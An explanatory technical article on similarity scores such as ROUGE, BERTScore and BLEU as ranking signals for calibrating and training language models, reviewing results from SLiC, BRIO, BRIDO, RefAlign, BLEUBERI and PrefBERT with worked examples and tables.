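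Because ROUGE requires exact matches, it can rank a paraphrase below a text with a different meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". Two other word-matching scores, BLEU and METEOR, rank "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". ROUGE-1 makes the same mistake, because the first candidate shares two words with the reference and the paraphrase shares only one.

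| Candidate | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people like visiting places abroad | people, like | 2/5 | 2/4 | 0.44 |
| consumers prefer imported cars | cars | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

Calibration on this pair would make the sentence about travel more likely and the accurate paraphrase less likely. ROUGE is also weak at detecting changes in word order. Swapping cause and effect in "A because B" leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged. If the two clauses are long, the swap breaks only a few of the word pairs that ROUGE-2 counts.

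### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It uses a pretrained model such as BERT to produce a vector, called an embedding, for each token in a text. These embeddings are contextual, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, checked this with the word "bank". They embedded 500,000 sentences and searched for the vectors nearest to "bank" in a sentence about money and in one about a river. Each search returned sentences with the right meaning.

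The computation has four steps.

1. Embed the candidate and the reference separately, and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every candidate token with every reference token. For vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their components. The results form a matrix with one row per candidate token and one column per reference token.
3. Take the highest value in each row and average these values to get precision. Take the highest value in each column and average those to get recall.
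4. Combine precision and recall into F with the same formula as for ROUGE.

Suppose the candidate has two tokens and the reference has three, with these similarities:

| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate token 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Candidate token 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Best in column | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | |

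Precision is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, recall is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70, and F is 2 × 0.85 × 0.70 / 1.55, or about 0.77. Recall is lower because the third reference token's best match, candidate token 2, has a similarity of only 0.4. Candidate token 2 also matches reference token 2, which the method allows because it finds the best match for each token independently.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that gives rare words more weight, since they usually carry more of the meaning. If the third reference token had three times the weight of the others, recall would fall to (0.9 + 0.8 + 3 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.58. The weighting clearly helped with image captions but only sometimes with translations, so they left it out of most of their tests.

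Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, and even unrelated sentences score high. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline b by averaging the scores of a million random sentence pairs, then report (score − b) / (1 − b). In the documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13*, the same example texts have an F of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it, which implies a baseline of about 0.83 for English. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the candidates, so it doesn't affect a rank loss. But it makes the differences between scores about six times as large, which affects a margin loss because its required gap depends on those differences.

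BERTScore takes more computation than ROUGE but is still fast. On a single consumer graphics card, Zhang and colleagues scored 192.5 pairs of sentences per second. At that rate, scoring 15 candidates for each CNN/DailyMail article would take about six hours, or somewhat longer because the summaries are several sentences long. BERTScore is still used for evaluation. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, includes it among its metrics for generated descriptions of traffic scenes.

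### Why ranking suits these scores

A model cannot easily learn directly from a similarity score such as ROUGE, because text is generated by choosing discrete tokens, which leaves no gradient from the score of a finished text back to the model's parameters. Earlier systems therefore often used such scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which works best when each token has its own share of the reward.

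Schmidt and Hofmann explain why it is hard to divide an n-gram score among the words of a text. One approach credits each word with the rise in the score when the model adds it. With a precision-based score, a perfect copy of the reference earns the full reward for its first word and nothing for the rest, because precision is already at its maximum. They propose a reward based on BERT embeddings that splits into one contribution per word, and find it a more effective training signal than n-gram rewards for generating text without an input.

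Calibration avoids the difficulty because it needs only one score for each finished candidate. The gradient comes from the candidates' likelihoods, which the model computes, and the score only determines which likelihoods should rise. A developer can therefore switch from ROUGE to BERTScore, or to any other score, without changing the rest of the procedure.

### SLiC's similarity score

SLiC uses a variant of BERTScore that takes its vectors from the model in training. PEGASUS, like BART, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Zhao and colleagues run the candidate and the reference through the decoder and use its output state at each token as that token's vector. They then compute precision, recall and F as in BERTScore, but for spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, and add up the four F values:

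s(candidate, reference; input) = F₁ + F₂ + F₄ + F₈

The longer spans make the score more sensitive to word order. In the example above, suppose the similarity of two spans is the average similarity of their tokens, compared position by position. The candidate's only two-token span then has a similarity of (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 with the first two reference tokens. Reversing the candidate's tokens while keeping their vectors the same would leave F₁ unchanged but lower the two-token span's best match to (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45.

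Zhao and colleagues list three advantages of this similarity score over external metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore. It adds very little computation and requires no additional model. It differs from the metrics they use for evaluation, which reduces the risk of training the model to exploit those metrics' flaws. It also depends on the input, whereas ROUGE and BERTScore compare only the two output texts.

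The first advantage is modest because BERTScore already runs quickly. The third could matter more. In an article about a single firm, "the company" and the firm's name mean the same thing, and a decoder with access to the article can represent them similarly. BERT receives only the summary, which may not show that the two terms are equivalent. The drawback is that the score also depends on what the model has learned. If its decoder states are nearly the same for a correct date and a wrong one, the ranking will hardly separate them.

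### How the three SLiC scores compare

Zhao and colleagues calibrated the same fine-tuned model with three scores: ROUGE, the decoder-state score, and a simpler version of the decoder-state score that uses token embeddings. Token embeddings are the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any processing, so a word has the same vector in every text. The table gives ROUGE-1 for each dataset and the relative gain in combined ROUGE.

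| Score | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM | RedditTIFU-long | SAMSum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned only) | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 | – |
| ROUGE | 46.47 | 47.86 | 29.92 | 54.82 | 3.26% |
| Decoder states | 46.55 | 47.88 | 29.86 | 54.72 | 3.20% |
| Token embeddings | 46.51 | 47.04 | 29.78 | 53.71 | 1.64% |

ROUGE and decoder-state similarity are effectively tied as ways to rank candidates, differing by about 0.02 points of combined ROUGE. This is a good result for decoder states because evaluating with ROUGE favored the model trained on it.

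Token embeddings achieved half the gain, with most of the shortfall on SAMSum, where they brought no improvement, and XSUM, where they made the model slightly worse. They matched the other scores on CNN/DailyMail and nearly did so on the Reddit stories. Copying doesn't fully explain these differences, although context may matter less where summaries mostly copy words from the input. In CNN/DailyMail, 88% of the summary words appear in the article, but the share is 68% for both the Reddit stories and SAMSum. Zhao and colleagues conclude that representations that depend on context and input are beneficial, but the experiment can't separate the two because token embeddings lack both. A comparison with BERTScore, which uses context but not the input, would have separated them.

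All three runs used the same fixed learning rate and the expected reward loss, which multiplies each candidate's share of probability by its score. The size of the scores therefore mattered as well as their order, and a score that differs little between candidates gives a weaker training signal even if it ranks them correctly. This could be part of the reason token embeddings did worse, although a weak signal alone would not explain the decline on XSUM. How the three scores compare under a rank loss, which uses only their order, is still unknown.

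For their final models, Zhao and colleagues used the decoder-state score with the rank loss on a 2-billion-parameter model and eight datasets. The table shows ROUGE-L before and after calibration.

| Dataset | Task | Fine-tuned | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Summarize news | 41.41 | 44.88 |
| XSUM | Summarize news in one sentence | 41.41 | 42.08 |
| RedditTIFU-long | Summarize stories | 23.24 | 25.51 |
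| SAMSum | Summarize chats | 44.83 | 45.89 |
| SQuAD QG | Write a question for a given answer | 52.59 | 53.28 |
| MSMARCO NLG | Answer a query from passages | 70.73 | 71.06 |
| WebNLG | Describe structured data | 62.56 | 65.06 |
| CommonGen | Write a sentence from given concepts | 58.82 | 60.13 |

Every score rose, by 0.33 to 3.47 points. The calibrated models used beam search with 10 beams, while the fine-tuned ones used 5, but this probably didn't inflate the gains much. In a separate test on the four summarization datasets, going from 5 to 10 beams slightly lowered the ROUGE-L of a fine-tuned model of the same size.

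### Training on ROUGE or on BERTScore

Liu and colleagues trained two BRIO models on CNN/DailyMail, one with candidates ranked by ROUGE and the other with candidates ranked by BERTScore. They then evaluated both models with both metrics.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.29 | 21.17 | 41.09 | 27.38 |
| BRIO, ordered by ROUGE | 47.78 | 23.55 | 44.57 | 32.11 |
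| BRIO, ordered by BERTScore | 47.53 | 23.22 | 44.37 | 32.59 |

The BERTScore values appear to be rescaled and multiplied by 100. With a baseline of 0.83, the increase from 27.38 to 32.59 would be from about 0.877 to 0.886 on the raw scale, so the sizes of the BERTScore and ROUGE gains are not comparable, but the proportion of each gain that carries over is. The model trained on BERTScore achieved 93% of the ROUGE-1 gain of the model trained on ROUGE, which in turn achieved 91% of the BERTScore gain of the model trained on BERTScore.

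Liu and colleagues infer from this that the improvement does not come from exploiting the potential weaknesses of individual metrics. The inference is sound for weaknesses that only one of the two metrics has. If the model trained on ROUGE had merely learned to match exact words at the expense of meaning, its BERTScore should not have risen almost as much as the other model's.

The inference does not extend to weaknesses that ROUGE and BERTScore share. Both measure closeness to the same reference text, and neither uses the article. A model that became better at imitating the references would improve on both metrics, even if its summaries became no more accurate or useful. Liu and colleagues note that the result shows considerable agreement between the two metrics. That agreement makes BERTScore a less independent check on ROUGE.

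ROUGE and BERTScore both average over the whole text, so a single serious error has little effect on either score. If a 50-word summary is identical to its reference except for one wrong name, its ROUGE-1 is 0.98. Its BERTScore is probably similarly high, since the other 49 tokens match almost perfectly and the wrong name may resemble the right one.

Zhang and colleagues measured a related weakness with sentence pairs that use nearly the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They calculated how often each metric would score a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On ordinary pairs of questions, ROUGE-L was right 74.0% of the time and BERTScore 76.1%. On the pairs with swapped words, ROUGE-L fell to 53.6% and BERTScore to 68.5%. BERTScore is more robust but still gets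 almost a third of these comparisons wrong, so a gain on both metrics is weak evidence that a model relates its facts to each other correctly.

Flaws in the references are another possible shared weakness, but the BRIO results are more encouraging here. In the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 of the 11,490 reference summaries contain the phrase "click here", left over from a link on the news site. BART produced the phrase in 96 of its summaries, but the calibrated model never did. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely had a high ROUGE score. This is plausible because only 3% of references contain the phrase, so a candidate with it will usually be compared with a reference without it.

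Ranking by similarity can therefore filter out flaws that occur rarely and unpredictably in the references, but not traits that most references share, because candidates with those traits score higher. For example, 49% of the word pairs in the reference summaries do not appear in the article, and calibration raised BART's proportion from 9% to 24%. This trait may be harmless or even desirable, since it indicates paraphrasing instead of copying. But the same process would move a model towards a common fault, such as details that the article does not support. Zhao and colleagues note that XSUM's reference summaries sometimes contain such details. Ranking by decoder states does not remove this risk, because it too rewards closeness to the reference. Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore would reveal the problem, so detecting it requires a judge who compares the summary with the article.

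## Where similarity scores and human preferences part

The CNN/DailyMail reference texts are highlights that the news sites published alongside the articles, not as replacements for them. The XSUM references are the articles' introductory sentences. Both kinds of reference often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, such as the name of an opinion piece's author. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) tested how calibrating a model towards such references affects its factual accuracy.

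BRIO, its uncalibrated base models and the reference summaries were scored with QAFactEval and G-Eval. QAFactEval generates questions about the named entities in a summary and checks whether the article supports the same answers. G-Eval prompts GPT-4 to rate the summary's consistency with the article from 1 to 5.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval | CNN/DailyMail, G-Eval | XSUM, QAFactEval | XSUM, G-Eval |
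|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.6 | 4.42 | 20.3 | 3.62 |
| BRIO | 65.9 | 4.45 | 19.0 | 3.70 |
| References | 48.6 | 4.43 | 15.1 | 3.70 |

The reference summaries score worst on QAFactEval, and calibration lowered the models' scores towards theirs, closing nearly half the gap on CNN/DailyMail. Some of that drop is probably an artifact, because QAFactEval gives higher scores to summaries that copy from the article, and BRIO copies less than its base model. GPT-4's accuracy ratings did not fall. The evidence that ranking by ROUGE makes summaries less accurate is therefore mixed, but ROUGE rose by more than three points while accuracy improved marginally at most.

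### Texts better than their reference

A similarity score can't rate a text above its reference, even if the reference is poor. *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot answers. To the question "What is my current bank account balance?", the answer labeled as better gives a balance of $105.39, which the chatbot must have invented. If that answer were the reference, a candidate with a different invented balance would outscore one stating that the chatbot has no access to the account.

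Lee and colleagues' own method, BRIDO, reduces the role of the reference. It scores each candidate by its average ROUGE similarity to the other candidates, on the assumption that there is one correct version of a fact but many wrong ones, so invented details will be in the minority. For candidate i out of N, the score is

score(i) = (Σ ROUGE(i, j) + α × ROUGE(i, reference)) / (N − 1 + α)

where the sum runs over every other candidate j and α is the weight of the reference. With α at 0, the method ignores the reference. On CNN/DailyMail, this version scored 75.5 on QAFactEval and 4.55 on G-Eval, better than BRIO on both, while its ROUGE-1 was about two points lower.

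The references still had some value. The best G-Eval consistency on both datasets came from using 32 candidates and setting α to 31, which gives the reference as much weight as all the other candidates together. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its candidates, BRIDO will reinforce it. Lee and colleagues did not have people rate the summaries.

### Small changes of meaning

A wrong number or an added negation, like the wrong name discussed earlier, hardly lowers a ROUGE score. If the reference is "Carl Reiner hosted the Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002", a summary that gives the wrong year or says Reiner did not host the awards can still match most of its words.

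| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Reiner hosted the Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2004 | No | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Carl Reiner never hosted the Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002 | No | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| The Directors Guild of America Awards took place on March 9, 2002, with Carl Reiner as presenter | Yes | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Both false sentences score higher than the true one. BERTScore penalizes the paraphrase less, but it failed on almost a third of the earlier word-swap comparisons.

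Under a rank loss, a small penalty for an error is enough to order two candidates correctly if they are otherwise identical. For example, an exact copy of the reference scores 1 and would rank above a copy with the wrong year. The order can be wrong when candidates also differ in phrasing, because a harmless rewording can lower the score more than a factual error does.

One possible remedy is to score names and numbers separately. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried this while training a model to reconstruct a short text from another language model's internal activations. Their anchor score is an F-measure of the overlap between the proper nouns and numbers in the original and those in the reconstruction. If the original contains Alice, Paris and 2024 and the reconstruction contains Alice and London, the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

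They ranked candidates by this score alone and trained with DPO. The anchor score rose from 0.232 to 0.242, but the reconstructions were no more useful for answering questions about the original text. An anchor score also can't detect a negation or a correct name in the wrong role. It works better alongside another score than as a replacement for one.

### Good answers that look unlike the reference

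Summaries of the same article have to share many of its names and facts, but answers to an open question may have little in common. Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in about 112,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of assistant conversations and found an average rescaled BERTScore of 0.054, barely above the 0 expected for two random sentences.

They see this as a reason for optimism, because if preferred and rejected answers differ so much, closeness to a preferred answer may indicate quality. But the figure also shows that two answers to the same prompt can look almost unrelated, so a second good answer may be no closer to the reference than a bad one.

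*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, includes an example where similarity scores and human preferences disagree. The prompt asks the model to sign a petition to save *The Exorcist* and to respond in 66 words. The reference is a real petition, which says that FOX has canceled the series and names other channels that could take it over.

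| Answer | Human rating (1–5) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 688 words, says the request is a misunderstanding | 1 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 58 words, supports the petition | 4 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

BERTScore ranks the answers in the wrong order, and ROUGE-L ranks them correctly by only 0.02. If these are unrescaled scores from the usual English model, both BERTScores are slightly below the roughly 0.83 that unrelated sentences receive. The prompt mentions neither the cancellation nor the channels, so an answer could only have matched the reference closely by luck. One example chosen to make a point can't show how often this happens, but many open-ended prompts have references that depend on similar unstated details.

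### Candidates that score alike

Calibration usually compares candidates from a single model, which may be similar in quality. A simple calculation shows why that is a problem. Suppose each score equals a candidate's true quality plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If two candidates differ in quality by d, the probability that their scores are in the right order is

P(correct order) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

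where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.03, a quality difference of 0.10 gives the right order 99% of the time, but a difference of 0.01 does so only 59% of the time.

A rank loss requires the same gap in log-likelihood whether a label is reliable or nearly random. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method used in several of the experiments below, has a similar weakness. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When the scores are close together, the division magnifies their differences.

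The gap between candidates' similarity scores depends on the task and on how the developer generates the candidates. In the BRIO experiments, which used diverse beam search, the best and worst candidate summaries of an article differed by about 20 ROUGE-1 points on average. A developer can measure this gap before training with almost no extra work.

### Training results against similarity scores

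The oldest relevant result comes from the 2020 project that collected the human comparisons later used in SLiC-HF. Its researchers optimized summaries of Reddit posts for ROUGE and, separately, for a reward model trained on the comparisons. Human judges preferred the summaries optimized for the reward model.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison with newer models and longer answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions from Reddit, general instructions and prompts derived from web documents. Each version had a different reward: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, or PrefBERT, a small learned score described below. GPT-4 rated the answers to the test prompts from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 of those prompts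 without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Training on either similarity score, ROUGE-L or BERTScore, lowered the ratings GPT-4 gave but left human ratings roughly unchanged. GPT-4's ratings fell much further for a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, from an average of 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore.

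Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, because the average reward rose by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore. This is plausible for ROUGE-L, but 0.25 would be a large rise for an unrescaled BERTScore. If the model did learn to raise its BERTScore that much without writing better answers, then BERTScore was a poor measure of answer quality.

Zhao, He and colleagues tested BERTScore in a setting closer to calibration. Their starting model generated eight reconstructions of each text, and they paired the reconstructions with the highest and lowest BERTScore against the original. They then ran one round of DPO on about 18,000 of these pairs. For comparison, they ranked reconstructions by how well another language model could answer a question using only the reconstruction. The question was about either the text's main point (gist) or a specific fact (detail).

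| Ranking for DPO | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Ranking by BERTScore changed almost nothing. The small drops in gist and detail are probably noise, since the gains from the paper's main method varied by about 0.01 between training runs. Surprisingly, BERTScore did not rise either, so the model was not exploiting a flawed score. Near-ties don't obviously explain the lack of improvement, because Zhao, He and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest score differences.

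The two question-based rankings improved gist and detail but lowered BERTScore by 0.06 to 0.08, so a developer who monitored only BERTScore would have rejected the better models. The comparison somewhat favors the question-based rankings because the same language model produced both the training scores and the final scores. No people judged the results. Reconstructing a text from activations is also an unusual task, but it has an original to match, so it should suit a similarity score better than open-ended writing does.

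### What RefAlign's 70% counts

The evidence for similarity scores comes mostly from work that uses strong models to write the references. Zhao, Xu and colleagues propose RefAlign, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for answers similar to a reference, with similarity usually measured by BERTScore. They support it with a test in which BERTScore "wins or is equal to" a reward model in about 70% of cases.

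The test used 600 prompts from three datasets. For each prompt, a model generated three answers, and the researchers added a fourth, which was either an answer people had rejected or the word "none". BERTScore and a reward model based on Llama 2 7B each chose the best of the four. GPT-4o then compared the two chosen answers twice, once in each order. The result counted as a tie if both methods had chosen the same answer, if GPT-4o rated the two equal, or if its verdict changed with the order.

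| Model that wrote the answers | Score | Score wins | Tie | Reward model wins | Score's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | BERTScore | 23.8% | 49.0% | 27.2% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | BERTScore | 20.2% | 53.5% | 26.3% | 43% |
| Zephyr 7B | METEOR | 13.8% | 49.9% | 36.3% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | METEOR | 15.5% | 49.2% | 35.3% | 31% |

About two-thirds of the 70% are ties. Counted the same way, the reward model wins or ties 76% to 80% of the time. Random choices would also score high on this measure. Two judges that each picked one of the three model-written answers at random would agree, and so tie, a third of the time. If they split the remaining cases evenly, each would win or tie 67% of the time.

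The share of wins without ties is more informative, and by that measure BERTScore came close to the reward model while METEOR was clearly worse. The result depends on the model that supplies BERTScore's embeddings. With five embedding models, BERTScore won between 14.5% and 23.8% of all comparisons, and it beat the reward model in only one of the ten combinations of embedding model and answer-writing model. These results suggest that BERTScore selected answers almost as well as one older reward model, according to GPT-4o.

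### Training with RefAlign

RefAlign's training results are stronger evidence than the 70% figure. For general instructions, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three answers to each prompt and picked the best as the reference. The model being trained then wrote two answers. RefAlign subtracts the two answers' average reward from each answer's reward, so it raises the probability of the answer closer to the reference and lowers the other's. The update grows with the difference in reward, up to a cap, so near-ties have little effect.

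The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SimPO, like the related method DPO, trains on preference pairs. Standard SimPO here uses pairs labeled by PairRM, as do DPO and SLiC-HF. The last row shows SimPO trained on pairs labeled by similarity to the reference instead.

| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% | 26.0% |
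| Fine-tuning on the references | 21.0% | 32.5% |
| SLiC-HF, PairRM labels | 24.1% | 26.9% |
| DPO, PairRM labels | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| SimPO, PairRM labels | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| RefAlign | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| SimPO, similarity labels | 35.9% | 39.3% |

The two SimPO rows are the most useful for calibration because they share a loss and differ mainly in how they rank candidates. Similarity labels scored 3.8 points higher than PairRM on Mistral and 5.4 points lower on Llama-3. They also drew on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to every training prompt, which PairRM did not have. The results show that similarity scores can produce useful rankings under these conditions, but not that they are better than a preference model given the same answers.

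RefAlign uses only the recall part of BERTScore, which does not fall when an answer adds irrelevant text. The models' answers grew longer as a result. The average length of Mistral's answers rose from 1,518 to 2,379 characters, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues report that their length correction had only a marginal effect.

### BLEU as a reward

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found good results with an even simpler score. BLEU measures precision for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four values and multiplies it by a penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference:

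BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For a candidate of c words and a reference of r words, the penalty is exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise. If there are several references, a run of words can match any of them, so a good answer has more chances to resemble one.

The first test measured how often BLEU scores matched human choices on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. The dataset has no reference answers, so nine language models wrote them.

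| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

BLEU came within a few points of the reward model in agreeing with human preferences when it had good references, but it did worse than choosing the longer answer when the references came from a weak model. Gemini's references may have worked less well than Claude's because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, so many of their word sequences had no possible match. With a reference from Claude, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with people about as often as BLEU did.

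Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. From 50,000 prompts, they selected the 5,000 on which a model's first answers had the lowest BLEU. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on the references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
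|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

As a training reward, BLEU worked nearly as well as the reward model for the 7B Qwen model and slightly better for Llama, though plain fine-tuning beat both on Llama. For the 3B Qwen model, BLEU achieved about 60% of the reward model's gain. Random rewards improved the 7B model little and made the 3B model worse, so the gains from BLEU depend on what it measures.

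Human ratings broadly agreed with the benchmarks. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models and rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of them. These figures include ties, so they are consistent with the models being about equal. In an automatic check of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model's answers also scored higher than those of the other two trained models on two of three question sets.

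### Why the results differ

The quality of the references explains much of the disagreement. Fine-tuning a model directly on the references is a simple way to test their quality. This improved every starting model in the BLEUBERI and RefAlign experiments, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it lowered GPT-4's average rating from 3.59 to 2.59. Many of their references were casual Reddit answers or the output of an older OpenAI model, and Qwen2.5 could probably already write better ones. Similarity training helped or hurt in the same cases as fine-tuning.

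Zhao, Xu and colleagues also changed the references while keeping the method the same. They used RefAlign to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer dangerous requests safely, and compared it with Beaver-v3.0, a model trained with PPO, a reward model and a separate model of harm. With references from PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o judged the RefAlign model more harmful than Beaver-v3.0 on 75% of 83 test questions. With references from Llama 3.3 70B, that share fell to 29%. Even with so few questions, the difference is too large to be chance.

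Poor references explain only part of the problem. In Li and colleagues' experiments, PrefBERT compared answers with the same references as ROUGE-L and BERTScore, yet training on its scores improved the model. A score trained to recognize which differences from a reference matter can evidently make better use of a mediocre reference.

How well BLEU matches human preferences also depends on the type of task. When Chang and colleagues grouped about 18,000 Chatbot Arena examples by subject, BLEU did best on writing and code and poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that it does poorly on mathematics because equivalent expressions can look very different. The writing result is harder to explain, since a creative prompt has many good answers. One possibility is that people comparing two chatbots often choose based on format, length and whether the answer follows the instructions, which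 a strong model's reference answer also reflects.

The most important difference for calibration may be how much the candidates differ in quality. The answers in Chatbot Arena come from different chatbots, some much more capable than others, so many of the choices are easy. Candidates from one starting model are harder to separate, and a score that agrees with people on 74% of Arena pairs could agree with them much less often on these candidates. BLEUBERI's training results show that BLEU can still be useful for comparing one model's answers. But Chang and colleagues mostly started with pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Those models' answers probably varied more in quality than those of the instruction-tuned models that Li and colleagues used.

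### Scores trained on human judgments

The main response to these limits is to keep the reference but train a model on rated examples to compare candidates with it. PrefBERT does this with ModernBERT, a text encoder with 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the candidate together and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, which they describe as human ratings. They converted each rating s to a target of (s − 1)/4 and minimized the squared error between the score and the target.

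PrefBERT processes both texts together, so it can learn that a missing word such as "not" matters more than a change of phrasing. BERTScore can't learn this because its matching rule is fixed. Liang and colleagues report that, on the *Exorcist* petition, PrefBERT gave 0.82 to the answer people rated 4 and 0.45 to the one they rated 1. The order is right, but a rating of 1 corresponds to a target of 0, so PrefBERT still scored the bad answer far too high.

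Training on PrefBERT raised GPT-4's average rating of the 3-billion-parameter model from 3.59 to 3.98. The average human ratings reported for the trained model are also above the starting model's 3.21, but they are inconsistent. The overall average is 3.36, which is lower than the averages for all three datasets (between 3.5 and 3.6), so at least one of these figures is wrong. The PrefBERT model also used headings, lists and similar formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29%, so some of its advantage may come from presentation.

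A learned score depends on the quality of its training data, and a model trained on that score can learn to exploit its errors. The 3-billion-parameter reward model in the same experiments gave higher scores to longer answers, and training on it produced 710-word answers that GPT-4 rated well but people did not. PrefBERT may be less vulnerable because it compares each answer with a reference, which a very long answer no longer resembles. Combining similarity scores with reward-model scores can also help. When Chang and colleagues put BLEU and a reward model's scores on a common scale and averaged them, the average agreed with people more often than either score alone.

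### Testing a score before training on it

A developer can test a similarity score the same way they would test an AI judge, by measuring how well it agrees with human choices that weren't used to build it.

1. Generate pairs of candidates from the starting model, with the same sampling method and the same kind of prompts as in training. Pairs from other models are likely to give too favorable a result.
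2. Have people choose the better text in each pair. They should see the input but not the reference, so that they judge quality instead of resemblance.
3. Calculate how often the score picks the same text, and do the same for the rule of always picking the longer one.
4. Group the pairs by the difference between their two scores and calculate the agreement for each group.

A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a poor score. If a score agrees with people on 64% of 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That would be clearly better than chance, but no better than the 65% that the length rule achieved on Chatbot Arena. The judges in SLiC-HF agreed with people on 71% to 73% of held-out pairs, which is a reasonable standard for a score meant to replace such a judge.

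The fourth step shows whether the score is usable on part of the data. If agreement is close to 50% for small differences and 75% for large ones, the developer can discard the close pairs and train on the rest. Reading some of the pairs where people and the score disagree is also worthwhile. If many involve wrong names, numbers or negations, the developer needs a score that checks the text against the input, because a different threshold won't help.

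Good agreement with human preferences does not guarantee good training results. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on references from several language models and compared each source's agreement with people to the quality of the trained model. The correlation was only 0.34, so it makes sense to try a short training run and have people judge its output before ranking candidates for the whole dataset.

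## The rank, margin, list rank and expected reward losses

Zhao and colleagues compared four calibration losses in the SLiC experiments. The formulas share these symbols:

- x is the input, and log P(y | x) is the log-likelihood of candidate y under the model in training.
- y₊ and y₋ are the better and worse of two candidates.
- s(y) is a candidate's quality score, which in SLiC is its similarity to the reference text.
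- i and j are positions in the list of candidates, sorted from best to worst.
- β is a positive constant that sets the size of the required gap. The developer chooses it separately for each loss.
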